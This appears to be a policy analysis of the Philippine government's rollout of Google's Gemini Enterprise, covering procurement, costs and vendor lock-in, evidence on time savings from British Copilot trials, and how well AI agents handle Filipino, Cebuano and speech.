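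In August, Google announced new ways to manage these charges, according to *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini Enterprise* (Kelly, 2026). Customers can pay for extra use on top of per-user subscriptions, so that an agent does not reach its token limit in the middle of a job. They can also commit to a level of spending in return for cheaper tokens, and set "hard monthly caps" for each project.

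A cap makes sense for the fertiliser brief, because an analyst can wait until next month, but it could do harm in a citizen service that explains disaster relief. Questions would surge after a typhoon, and the cap could cut off the service when people most needed it. DICT would need an emergency budget for that agent, or a simpler page of answers that stays up after the budget is spent.

### The 30 percent saving

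In July 2026, PS-DBM advertised savings of "up to 30 percent" on Google products. The savings apply to cloud computing services, such as servers and storage, when an agency commits to using them for a year. PS-DBM did not apply the figure to Gemini Enterprise licences.

Even for cloud computing, the saving depends on a good forecast. An agency with the full 30% discount pays 70% of the normal price for everything it committed to, including what it doesn't use. If it uses less than 70% of that amount, it would have paid less without the discount. This could easily happen to an agency that reserves computing power for a citizen service and then launches the service six months late.

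### Is central buying a good deal?

At the March event, a budget undersecretary told procurement officers that bulk buying gets the government "the cheapest possible cost". This is plausible, because PS-DBM obtained discounts that grow with volume, whereas Google's British price list has no volume discount even on spending above £5 million a year. But PS-DBM's announcements do not compare its Gemini price with what a single agency could negotiate.

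Before software was sold on the eMarketplace, each agency had to do more of the purchasing work itself. The Philippine Information Agency's *Procurement of One (1) Lot Google Workspace* (2025) is a request for quotations on 350 one-year licences, with a budget of 1,876,200 pesos, or about 5,361 pesos per licence. It specified Google, so suppliers could compete on price but not offer a different product. The eMarketplace removes this competition between resellers and relies on PS-DBM to get a better price from one of them.

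The claims about speed are less well supported. Amenah Pangandaman, then the budget secretary, said the eMarketplace would cut the usual process from three months to 60 days, Newsbytes.PH reported. But DBM, the budget department, had used nearly the same numbers for the time from the opening of bids to the award of a contract, a stage that an eMarketplace order does not have. An order might take only about a week if the licences are already in the agency's plan, because PS-DBM and the agency each have three days for their checks and the merchant can deliver software online.

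Section 22 also requires the system to keep an audit trail. This is an advantage over having records of hundreds of separate purchases in agencies' own files, although the trail shows who bought a licence and not whether anyone used it. The trail also gives PS-DBM the figures that DICT and Google Cloud left out in June. A quarterly count of Gemini Enterprise licences by agency would make DICT's progress much easier to judge, and the Act's principle of transparency seems to favour publishing one.

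As a central buyer, PS-DBM can collect complaints from many agencies and remove a poorly performing merchant from the store, but its bad decisions can also affect the whole government. PS-DBM stopped buying laptops after a scandal over the prices and specifications of equipment for the education department, according to Rosal (2026) in *DBM bringing laptops back to gov't e-marketplace*. Its director told Rosal that it would no longer "simply procure a single set of specifications". PS-DBM should likewise not let one standard package of AI tools become the default, because a clerk who looks up permits does not need the same edition as an economist who runs agents all day.

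### Where are the rivals?

The director also said in March that the new arrangement "fosters greater competition", but it is hard to see how while Google is the only software company named in the store. Section 11 of the Act generally stops agencies from naming a brand in their specifications unless they can justify it, for example because the product must work with equipment they already have. On the eMarketplace, however, buyers choose branded products from a list. If the list has only one brand of AI agent, the comparison between brands that Section 11 protects may never happen.

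Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google's competitor in cloud computing, met PS-DBM on 22 April 2026 to discuss joining the eMarketplace. They discussed a "curated menu" of AWS cloud services, and AWS offered to train PS-DBM's staff in AI and cloud computing, according to PS-DBM (2026). When PS-DBM announced in July that cloud computing was available on the eMarketplace, it mentioned only Google's services.

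Agencies are not legally required to choose Google. Under the GPPB circular, an agency can buy common-use items elsewhere if the store's product does not meet its technical needs, or if its procurement committee decides that another source is more efficient, practical or economical. The committee needs a written justification, and the agency has to inform PS-DBM. A department with a good reason to prefer a Microsoft assistant could therefore buy one, but the extra paperwork may lead a small town with one procurement officer to choose Google.

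Other governments buy centrally but use more suppliers. The US Department of Homeland Security buys software from more than 70 companies through a single reseller, Carahsoft, under a $2.7 billion contract (Wilkinson 2026, *DHS consolidates software purchasing under $2.7B Carahsoft contract*). It also has cloud agreements with competing companies, including one worth up to $876 million with Google (Edwards 2026, *Google Public Sector Lands $876M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract*) and one worth up to $568 million with Oracle (Edwards 2026, *Oracle Books Potential $568M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract*). Britain is centralising £1 billion of cloud purchases, partly to give British firms a better chance (Woollacott 2026, *Government launches new cloud buying program*). Agencies therefore depend on Google because of what PS-DBM has put in the store so far, and PS-DBM could change that by adding rivals.

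### What leaving would involve

On paper, leaving is cheap. Google charges nothing for extracting data, according to its British price list. An agency that only uses the app to search its own records may have little to extract anyway. A city's permits, for example, stay in the city's database, where the next product can read them.

The agents are harder to move. Staff can copy their written instructions into another product, but a different model may respond to them differently. A developer might also have to rebuild the connectors and set up the access rules and approval steps again. If a city had 30 agents and each took five working days to rebuild and test, the move would take 150 working days of staff time, even though Google charges no exit fee. The stored memory and saved skills of Google's October agent would add to this work.

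Workspace is harder to leave than the app. An office that moves its email, calendars and shared documents to Google has to move them all again if it leaves, and its employees have to learn new software. Switching to another company's model on Google's developer platform does not end the dependence on Google, because the agency remains a Google customer.

An agency can reduce these costs by preparing before it buys. It can store the agents' instructions, the connector code and a set of test questions outside Google's systems. The test questions are especially useful because the agency can also use them to test a competitor's product. Section 13 of the Act already requires agencies to consider a purchase's cost over its whole life, including disposal, and that should include the cost of rebuilding 30 agents. An exit plan would not resolve the separate concern about foreign access to government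 data.

Under Google's terms for Workspace business editions, customers on the flexible plan can leave at any time, while those on the annual plan must pay for the full year even if they cancel early. The cheapest edition costs $8.40 a month on the flexible plan and $7 a month, or $84 a year, on the annual plan. Ten months on the flexible plan also cost $84, so the annual plan saves money only for customers who stay longer than that. The eMarketplace may have different terms, which an agency should check before a trial.

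The partnership that DICT and Google Cloud called "multi-year" does not commit each agency to buying for several years. Section 9 of the Act requires a national agency to get permission from the budget department before it starts buying for a multi-year project. An agency with one-year licences can leave every year, but it may also face a new price each time.

### When the discount ends

American agencies received a far lower price than any on the British list. GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, announced a "Gemini for Government" package at $0.47 per agency, not per user. GSA described the offer as valid through 2026, but Carahsoft's purchasing guide gave the end date as 30 September 2026, the last day of the US government's financial year. The package included 1,000 users, and Google added more at no cost during the promotion.

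After that, customers had to renew at a price per user. At the $35 list price, an agency with 1,000 users would go from paying 47 cents to $420,000 a year. Large agencies can probably negotiate a lower price, but by then their staff will have built agents and become used to the software, so a threat to leave will be less believable. While the tools are nearly free, an agency should find out whether the time saved would justify the new bill.

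The American offer at least shows how far Google will lower its price to win government users. The Philippines has less buying power than the US government, but PS-DBM could still ask for a low introductory price. It should negotiate a limit on the renewal price at the same time. A British reseller's price list, *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026), says Google may raise its list prices at any time. The reseller would apply any increase to new orders but not to existing contracts.

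Google can also change what a product includes. It once built Gemini into Workspace and raised the yearly-plan price of the Business Standard edition from $12 to $14 a month, according to IT Pro's *Google Workspace is getting a Gemini makeover*. Customers who had been paying $32 for Workspace with a Gemini add-on then paid much less, but those who did not want Gemini paid about 17% more.

Australia's federal government instead runs its own shared AI platform for public servants, GovAI, and has added models from Google, Nvidia and other companies, iTnews reported in *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*. A government that runs its own platform can replace a model that becomes too expensive while staff keep using the same service. It also has to pay engineers to build and maintain that service, whereas a Philippine agency that buys Gemini Enterprise leaves most of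 this work to Google. As a smaller first step, DICT could make sure the agents it builds for citizens can run on at least one other company's platform.

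## How many public servants use it, and will it save them time?

In early December 2026, the public could not tell how many Philippine public servants used the Gemini Enterprise app. Since June, neither DICT nor Google Cloud appears to have published the number of licences, the agencies that ordered them, the number of people trained or any usage figures. The only public numbers are still the targets of 50,000 and 200,000 people. Agencies can order through the eMarketplace without announcing it, so the lack of figures doesn't mean the rollout has stalled.

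### Two targets and two million workers

The Civil Service Commission, which oversees government staffing, counted 2,098,943 government employees on 30 June 2025, according to Malaya's *CSC data shows gov't workforce now 2.1 million* (2025). The first 50,000 users would be 2.4% of that workforce, and 200,000 would be 9.5%. The workforce had grown by 61,487 in a year, more than the number of people DICT plans to equip at first.

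That count leaves out "job order" and "contract of service" workers, whom agencies hire for limited periods without making them employees. There were 832,812 of them in June 2023, according to Malaya's *Government employees near 2M mark*. Adding them to the 2025 count gives about 2.93 million people and lowers the two shares to 1.7% and 6.8%. The total is rough because the counts are two years apart, but it is consistent with *1/3 of government workers have no security of tenure, CSC data shows* (Cruz, 2025). DICT did not say whether contract workers count towards its targets. If agencies give licences only to permanent staff, some of the clerks who process applications may not get one.

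The total also includes teachers and nurses, who spend much of their day away from a desk, so the targets cover a larger share of office workers. A tenth of a workforce is a normal share for an early programme to cover. The US state of North Carolina is offering 10,000 Gemini licences, enough for up to 10% of the staff at each eligible agency, according to the state information technology department's *AI Enterprise Literacy Pilot* page.

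### DICT's own experience

DICT used Google Workspace with Gemini before it promoted Gemini Enterprise to other agencies. Almost everything public about the results comes from a Google promotional video featuring interviews with two DICT officials. According to Google, Workspace connects DICT's 17 regional offices and thousands of employees, and Gemini helps staff write position papers, legislative briefings and memos.

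The most impressive claim comes from Miguel Planas, an assistant secretary, who said some businesses used to wait three to five months for a licence from DICT and now wait three to five days, thanks to a "Gemini-powered registration platform". Google did not give the number of applications, the type of licence or the share of applications that still take longer. It also blamed the earlier delays on red tape and disconnected systems, so an ordinary online form and fewer signatures might have produced much of the improvement without a language model.

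The claims about drafting are less consistent. Planas said Gemini had halved the time to draft initial policy briefings, while Google wrote in its summary that policy drafting had fallen from several days to a few hours. Halving three eight-hour days would still leave twelve hours. Both statements could be true if one refers to the first draft and the other to the whole process, including comments from colleagues, but Google did not explain how either was measured.

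The other official in the video, undersecretary Faye Condez-de Sagon, credited Workspace with better version control and audit trails. A reorganisation in August 2026 appears to have displaced her, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT elevates career officials as revamp displaces usec, asec* (2026). Aguda has also left, so DICT appears to have lost two of the senior officials who vouched for the tools.

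Google made a similar video about the social welfare department, *How DSWD accelerates service delivery with Google Workspace and Gemini*. The department uses shared drives and chat to coordinate its offices during disasters, and had begun "exploring" Gemini. The two departments show that Philippine agencies can use Google's tools, but Google chose both examples, and neither comes with data outsiders could check.

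### What British civil servants reported

The best public evidence on office AI in government comes from Britain, where several departments tested Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, and it competes with Gemini in Workspace.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the largest test, in which twelve government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 employees from October to December 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 of them estimated in a survey how much time they saved each day, choosing from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". The researchers used the midpoint of each range, and 60 minutes for the top one, to calculate an average saving of 26 minutes a day. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, and 82% did not want to go back to working without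 Copilot.

The people who answered the survey were probably more enthusiastic about Copilot than those who did not. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. An agency pays for those idle licences too. If the active 80% saved 26 minutes and everyone else saved nothing, the average saving per licence would be about 21 minutes.

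The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers could not find out what people did with the time they saved. They also left Copilot's agents out of the analysis because Microsoft introduced them partway through. Participants who tried them anyway found that the agents had trouble identifying which documents in a folder an answer came from, which is a serious weakness for a permit search.

### Diaries and stopwatches

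The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is smaller but more informative. The department took part in the cross-government trial and evaluated its own 1,000 licences separately. About 70% went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. Licence holders kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department analysed 300 diaries describing 1,424 uses.

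The department then made a correction that most surveys lack, counting time as a loss if people did not use Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving per task from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, and from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming. Drafting documents still saved the most time, at 1.3 hours. Generating images and scheduling meetings took more time than they saved.

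The department also watched 11 people do short test tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares the timings with the diary figures for the closest category.

| Task | Saving in diaries, after correction | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
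| Summarising reports | 48 min | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 min | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 0 min | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 36 min | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

So few people took part that one skilled Excel user could change a whole row of results, and the Department for Business and Trade treated the timings only as a supplement to the diaries. The large gain in summarising is still encouraging for the Gemini Enterprise app, since analysts spend much of their time reading long documents. The Excel result is a warning for the fertiliser brief, which depends on accurate numbers. Users reported saving more than half an hour on data analysis, but in the test they took longer than their colleagues and made more mistakes.

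The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But productivity was not one of the evaluation's main questions and little data was collected on it, so Copilot may still have made the department more productive.

### Why the numbers disagree

To report a saving, people have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and they probably guess more generously if they enjoyed using it. Usage data can help check whether the guesses are plausible. At the Department for Business and Trade, the average licence holder took 1.14 actions with Copilot per working day. To save the 26 minutes a day reported in the cross-government survey, they would have to save about 23 minutes per action. That is possible for a long report but not for an email that takes seven and a half minutes to write.

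Some of the time one person saves is also lost by someone else. A civil servant can finish a set of slides eight minutes sooner, but if the slides are full of errors, the colleague who corrects them may lose half an hour. The civil servant would honestly report saving time, even though the office as a whole would be slower.

Even real time savings may not increase output. Some of the British staff used the time for work they considered more valuable, while others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime. Rest may well improve an employee's work, but an agency's permit statistics would not show it. Another step in the process may also be the bottleneck. If a building official finds pending applications 20 minutes faster but the fire bureau still inspects ten buildings a week, applicants will wait as long as before.

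### Newer results, and the missing trial of agents

In January 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which had also taken part in the cross-government trial, published a study with a proper comparison group, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. The researchers surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 employees without a licence, chosen to match the users' grades and business areas. They then used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for measured differences between the groups, such as job type and enthusiasm for AI.

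They estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks". This may be an average over the eight tasks rather than a daily total, because the estimates for finding information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) were higher. That makes it hard to compare with the 26 minutes in the cross-government trial. Users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

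This is the strongest of the three studies because it has a comparison group, but all its measurements are self-reported. Staff volunteered for licences or were nominated by colleagues, and nobody measured their work before the trial. If the volunteers were already faster at writing emails, the regression could have overestimated Copilot's effect. The trial also excluded frontline staff, such as those in job centres, but DICT wants to equip frontline workers too.

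No government appears to have published a comparable trial of AI agents. The British staff mostly asked for a summary or a draft and then read it. An agent that works alone for an hour could save far more time, and the models have improved a great deal since early 2025. But it could also spend that hour producing wrong work that somebody has to find and undo. The British results are therefore a reasonable guide to how Philippine staff might use the app for emails and summaries, but a poor guide to the fertiliser brief.

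### DICT's four measures

Frequency of use is the easiest to collect of the four measures that DICT and Google Cloud promised in June, because the software records it, but the result depends heavily on how it is defined. In Britain, about 80% of licence holders across government used Copilot at least once a month. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64% used it in an average week and 30% on an average working day. If the first 50,000 Filipino users behaved the same way, DICT could correctly report 40,000 monthly users, 32,000 weekly users or 15,000 daily users. The 80% "adoption rate" that Google Cloud reports for the 18,000 staff of the US Food and Drug Administration also depends on the definition. Agents make frequency even less useful, because an agent that checks fertiliser prices overnight generates activity whether or not anyone reads its brief.

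User satisfaction matters because people avoid software they dislike, but it is a weak measure of quality. In the British diaries, users were satisfied with at least 74% of their data analysis tasks, the same kind of work that went badly in the timed test. DICT should collect satisfaction scores to find out where staff are struggling, but not treat them as evidence that the work is correct.

Productivity is the measure that matters most, and DICT has not defined it. A permit office could track completed applications per employee, the median wait and the share of decisions it later had to correct. It would need all three, since an office can easily process more applications by checking them less carefully. It would also need figures from before it adopted the app.

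Cost savings are easy to exaggerate. If 1,000 employees each save 20 minutes a day, the time can be worth a large sum on paper, but the agency still pays the same salaries. It saves cash only if it spends less on something, such as overtime or outside consultants. The quickest way to show a saving might be to let job-order contracts expire, but then the workers with the least protection would lose their jobs. DICT should report cash savings separately from the estimated value of staff time, and explain where the cash came from.

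Training is also worth measuring, and DICT would learn more by testing whether staff can spot a wrong answer than by counting how many attended a webinar. British users who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves Copilot were significantly more satisfied than others, while up to four hours of formal departmental sessions made no significant difference. Keen users may simply be more willing to teach themselves.

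### A fair comparison

DICT could get much better evidence than the British trials provided, at little extra cost. It cannot equip everyone at once anyway, so it would only have to choose the order by lottery, which researchers call a stepped-wedge design. For example, if 120 city permit offices agreed to take part, DICT could randomly divide them into three groups of 40 and equip one group at a time.

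| Group | Jan–Mar 2027 | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Without the app | With | With | With |
| B | Without | Without | With | With |
| C | Without | Without | Without | With |

All 120 offices would record their waiting times and errors from January. If the median wait fell from 30 days to 24 in group A after it got the app, but also fell from 30 days to 28 in groups B and C, two of group A's six days probably had another cause, such as fewer applications. The estimated effect of the app would be four days. Every office would have the app before DICT's eighteen months end in December 2027, so the trial would not delay the larger target.

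The lottery should select offices rather than individuals, because colleagues share work and copy each other's methods. The results should include employees who got a licence and never used it, since the city pays for those licences too. A reviewer who does not know which offices have the app should check a sample of permits from all three groups, to catch any office that got faster by being less careful.

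The main obstacle is that DICT does not run the cities and each agency orders its own licences. DICT could offer free or discounted licences to offices that accept a place in the lottery. North Carolina's pilot also introduces Gemini in phases, but only to monitor adoption and keep the rollout smooth. Employees there must request a licence and get their manager's approval, so comparing users with non-users would have the same problem with volunteers as the British studies.

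Even with a lottery, Google may change the model halfway through the year, and the trial would then measure a mixture of versions. Comparing offices with and without the app in the same quarter would at least separate the effects of that change from seasonal effects, and the later groups would show whether the newer version works better.

### How many minutes pay for a licence?

A simple formula gives the time an employee must save for a licence to pay for itself:

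minutes to save per working day = 480 × monthly licence price ÷ monthly staff cost

The 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour day. If we assume a licence costs ₱1,800 a month and an employee costs ₱30,000, the licence costs 6% as much as the employee, so it has to save 6% of the employee's time, or 480 × 1,800 ÷ 30,000 = 28.8 minutes a day. The working days in the month cancel out because the licence and the salary cover the same days. The staff cost should include the employer's contributions and benefits as well as pay. The table shows other combinations, all of which are assumptions rather than actual eMarketplace prices.

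| Monthly staff cost | Licence at ₱900 | Licence at ₱1,800 | Licence at ₱3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₱20,000 | 22 min | 43 min | 72 min |
| ₱30,000 | 14 min | 29 min | 48 min |
| ₱60,000 | 7 min | 14 min | 24 min |
| ₱100,000 | 4 min | 9 min | 14 min |

Lower-paid staff must save more time to justify a licence, because the software costs roughly the same whoever uses it, while an hour of a clerk's time costs the government less than an hour of an economist's. If Filipino staff saved the 26 minutes that British staff reported, a ₱1,800 licence would pay for itself for anyone who costs more than about ₱33,000 a month. A clerk who costs ₱20,000 a month would have to save 43 minutes, far more than the British average. This is another argument for giving such a clerk a cheaper edition, or no licence until a trial shows a benefit.

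If only 80% of employees with a licence use it, each active user in the ₱30,000 example has to save 36 minutes instead of 29 to cover the cost of the unused licences. The charges for heavy use that Kelly described would also raise the target. If every licence is used, an extra ₱600 a month per employee would raise it from 29 minutes to 38. Agencies also have to pay for connectors, for cleaning up access settings and for the time staff spend correcting mistakes.

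Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. Neurodivergent staff at the Department for Business and Trade were more likely than their colleagues to recommend Copilot, and one user with ADHD felt it had "levelled the playing field". Some non-native English speakers found that it improved their writing and made them more ambitious about their careers. This anecdotal evidence may be especially relevant in the Philippines, where many public servants write official documents in English as a second language.

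The biggest omission is the value to citizens of faster service. Suppose a shopkeeper pays ₱20,000 a month in rent for premises she cannot open until the city approves her permit. If the app helps the city approve it a month sooner, she avoids a month of wasted rent, which would cover eleven months of a ₱1,800-a-month licence, even if the official handling her application saves no time.

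## Can AI agents answer citizens reliably in Philippine languages?

A trip to city hall can cost someone a day's pay, and bringing the wrong document means a second trip. The AI agents that DICT plans for citizens would explain the procedure before people leave home. The best models can probably do this well in written Filipino, at least for national rules. There is much less evidence that they can do it in speech, in regional languages or for rules that differ between cities, and Google Cloud's examples from June involve all three.

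### The chatbot that already exists

DICT and Google Cloud do not appear to have launched any of the planned agents by early December 2026. But the eGovPH app has had an AI assistant since early 2025, and it already uses Google's technology. GIZGUIDE's *eGov AI "all-in-one" government assistant spotted* (2025) described a chatbot called "Juan", based on a language model trained by Google, and a translator for Philippine languages. DICT undersecretary David Almirol presented the app at a technology summit in 2026, and BitPinas' *DICT Usec* reported that its AI tools include Gemini. The app's developer, DICT eGovernment, has announced improvements to speech recognition and to the voice that reads answers aloud in Apple's app store listing.

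On paper, the app therefore already offered much of what the partnership promised citizens. eGovPH's *Your All-in-One Government AI Platform* offers guidance on government services at any hour and translation between "multiple Philippine languages", which it does not name. The main addition would be answers grounded in official documents.

GIZGUIDE reported that users of the existing eGovPH assistant had to specify that they wanted answers for the Philippines. According to YugaTech's *The eGovPH AI could start an automated future for the PH*, the assistant's developers had also failed to limit it to government services. DICT could have found both faults by asking the assistant a dozen ordinary questions before release. DICT may have corrected them since, but it does not appear to have published an error rate.

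Other parts of government have their own chatbots. The trade department introduced one for business compliance questions (InsiderPH, *DTI launches AI chatbot to improve frontline services nationwide*). Four local governments have built AI applications with the telecoms companies PLDT and Smart (Quiambao, 2026, *AI projects of LGUs to take spotlight at PLDT-Smart forum*). If DICT adds agents without coordinating with these offices, a shopkeeper could get different answers about the same permit from two government chatbots.

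### From a spoken question to an answer

Suppose a woman in Cebu City wants to open a barbecue stall and asks the app which papers she needs, speaking Cebuano with some English words. DICT has not published a design for its agents, but an agent that relies on retrieved documents would usually work as follows.

The software first has to recognise her words, perhaps over the noise of a market. If it misidentifies what she wants to sell, it may explain the rules for a different kind of business. The app can show her the transcribed question so she can correct it, although this helps less if she chose to speak because she has trouble reading.

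The agent then needs to know where the stall will be. She may not mention the city, because it is obvious to her. Her phone's location could be misleading if she lives in neighbouring Mandaue, so the agent should ask.

Next, the agent searches for the rules. Some steps are national, such as registering a business name with the trade department, but each city sets its own permit fees and requirements. If the document collection contains a guide from Quezon City but none from Cebu City, an ordinary search may return the Quezon City guide because it matches the question best. The answer would then cite a real government document that does not apply to her. To prevent this, the agent should discard other cities' documents before ranking the results, and tell her if nothing is left.

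Old documents cause a similar problem. Businesses paid the tax bureau an annual registration fee of ₱500 until a law abolished it in January 2024. A guide from 2023 would still list the fee, with nothing to show that it no longer applies. Each document therefore needs a responsible official, an effective date and a review date. Choosing the newest file is not enough, because an office may re-upload an old guide when it redesigns its website.

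Finally, the agent writes its answer in Cebuano. It should keep the official English names of the forms, since the clerk will probably ask for them by those names. It can also check its citations against the source documents before it displays the answer. Newsbytes.PH's *Startup taps AI to make PH laws searchable in plain language* (2026) described a Philippine legal search service that does this. Such a check would catch an invented rule but might not catch a real rule from the wrong city.

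Keeping the documents current would take more work than building the agent. The app connected 75 national agencies and about 900 local government offices in May 2025, according to Ogerio (2025), and each agency keeps its own systems. DICT would depend on hundreds of offices to report changes such as a new fee or a health centre's new hours. A new official website might help. Nazareno (2026) reported in *Philippines to adopt BetterGov.PH as official gov't portal* that DICT's eGov team was developing it with volunteer programmers. If the agents used the same pages that citizens read, people who noticed an outdated fee could report it, and correcting the page would also correct the agents' answers.

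### Explaining a rule and deciding a claim

The agents that Google Cloud described in June would explain procedures. GovInsider reported that citizens might soon also register a business or apply for relief by speaking or texting. Explaining a procedure and handling an application differ in their requirements and in the consequences of mistakes.

| Task | Question or request | What the agent needs | Possible mistake |
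|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a rule | "Which papers does a food stall need?" | Current documents for the right city | The owner brings the wrong paper |
| Check a record | "Has the city approved my permit?" | Proof of identity and a link to the city's database | The agent reveals another person's record |
| File an application | "Send in my relief claim" | The right form and the applicant's confirmation | A wrong address delays the payment |
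| Decide a claim | "Does this family qualify?" | Legal authority, evidence and a way to appeal | A family in need gets nothing |

DICT could get most of the benefit from the first task alone. BitPinas reported that people can already use the app to apply for financial aid, medical subsidies and clearances. An agent could explain the requirements and open the existing form for the citizen to fill in and send.

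Nothing in the announcement suggests that agents will decide claims, but a wrong explanation can have the same effect as a denial. If an agent mistakenly tells a family that it does not qualify for relief, the family may never apply, and no official will know that anything went wrong. According to *DEPDev chief warns against blind reliance on AI in gov't* (Lopez, 2026), the government's planning department urged agencies in September to keep humans accountable when they use AI to support decisions, but officials cannot review a claim that was never filed. The agent should therefore explain the conditions and offer the form even when the family seems not to qualify.

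### Written Filipino

The most useful published scores for Google's models come from *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025), a truthfulness test of 790 English questions machine-translated into Filipino, then checked and corrected by native speakers. Many of the questions could lead a model to repeat a popular falsehood. Each has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

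| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Filipino |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.7% | 57.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong about six times as often in Filipino as in English, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than three percentage points lower in Filipino. A claim that "Gemini" understands Filipino is therefore of little use unless it names the model. Short questions from citizens are simple tasks that might go to a Flash model.

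These models date from 2025. No comparable Filipino scores for Gemini 4 appear to be public, but newer models have very likely improved, since GPT-5 had already closed the gap. The test also gave the models no documents to consult. An agent that reads the correct permit guide has an easier task than a model answering from memory.

*FilBench* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025), a broader test, covered 27 models and 12 kinds of task in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano. Filipino is the standardised national language, based on Tagalog, and many linguists treat the two as the same language. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored between 72 and 73 out of 100, and no Gemini model was in the top ten. On average, the models scored about 86 on tasks such as classifying texts and finding names, 61 on cultural knowledge and only 17 on translation.

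GPT-4o's translation score of 46 understates its quality, because Miranda and colleagues measured how closely each translation matched the wording of a reference version, and a good translation can use different words. Native speakers scored about 78 on the same task. GPT-4o's score was about 60% of theirs, which still leaves a lot of bad translations.

Models often wrote far too much when the text was short, which matters for a citizen service because people tend to send chatbots short messages. Some models also answered in the wrong language. Adding one worked example to the instructions often corrected the language, though not always the meaning, so developers should add one but still have native speakers read the results.

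Another error came on a Philippine driving exam question about what a green arrow on a traffic signal means. Every model specialised in Southeast Asian languages answered that vehicles may not enter in that direction. Taking a majority answer from these models would not have helped, because they all made the same mistake.

Many Filipinos mix Tagalog and English in a single sentence (Taglish). *Batayan* (Montalan, Layacan and colleagues, 2025) included Taglish in a set of eight tasks for eight small models that anyone can download. Google's Gemma 2 scored 84 out of 100 for answering questions about Filipino texts. On Taglish posts about elections, it scored 71 for recognising whether a post was positive, negative or neutral, and 64 for recognising abuse. A version of Gemma 2 with extra training on Southeast Asian languages scored 76 and 73 on these two tasks. The gains suggest that local training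 data helps, but classifying a post is much easier than answering the person who wrote it.

### Cebuano, Ilocano and the rest

The Philippines has more than 185 languages. Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano cover about 61% of the population, according to Miranda and colleagues. FilBench left out Ilocano, Hiligaynon and Bikol because there was too little data, though a reading test in Ilocano exists. Each of these three languages has millions of speakers.

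Cebuano is better studied, but models confuse it with Tagalog. "Aso" means "smoke" in Cebuano and "dog" in Tagalog. When Miranda and colleagues gave several models the Cebuano proverb "where there is smoke, there is fire", one translated it as "If there is a dog, there is you." The same mistake could be dangerous if someone used the app to report smoke.

FilBench also tested translation from Cebuano into English but not from English into Cebuano. The woman with the barbecue stall needs the agent to explain mostly English documents to her in Cebuano, so FilBench's scores give no direct evidence about the quality of the answer she would read. Proto, the company that supplied the trade department's chatbot, says the chatbot learned Tagalog and Cebuano. Proto advertises that it automates "100%" of inquiries but gives no figure for how many answers are right.

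Newer research has not closed the gap. *PACUTE* (2026) tests whether models understand how Filipino words are built from roots and affixes, and calls for similar tests in Cebuano and Ilocano. In the meantime, an agent could answer in Filipino or English when its Cebuano is poor. Many Cebuanos would manage with this, but it would be least useful to people who need help in their own language.

### Speech and mixed language

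A model that handles written Filipino well may still misinterpret spoken Filipino. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nearly 600 hours of recordings in 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the two commercial models tested. Tagalog was the only language native to the Philippines, and the models had to transcribe it and translate it into English. Liao and colleagues also tested whether models could answer questions about a recording, but not in Tagalog. They judged speech translation "underwhelming" for every model across the languages they tested.

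Speech that mixes languages is harder still. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested eight speech systems on conversations that mix English with Yoruba, a West African language. The systems got 33% to 46% of the English words wrong, and at least 96.6% of the Yoruba words. They failed most often where a speaker switched into Yoruba. *MUSCAT* (2026) found that recognition was also significantly worse for English words in the middle of speech in other languages, such as German and Chinese.

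Systems may handle Tagalog much better than Yoruba, so the Yoruba numbers can't be applied to it. The same pattern of errors would still be a serious problem for a permit agent. "Wala pa akong barangay clearance" means "I don't have a barangay clearance yet." A system that catches only "barangay clearance," the familiar official term, could conclude that the speaker has one. An average error rate would not reveal this, because it counts a missed "wala" as one wrong word among many.

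The table shows what these Philippine-language tests cover.

| Language | Understanding text | Writing answers or translations | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino and Tagalog | Several tests, including one with Gemini | Translation and summaries | Transcription and translation |
| Taglish | Mood and abuse in short texts | Not tested | Not tested separately |
| Cebuano | Reading, names and topics | Only translation into English | Not tested |
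| Ilocano, Hiligaynon and Bikol | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

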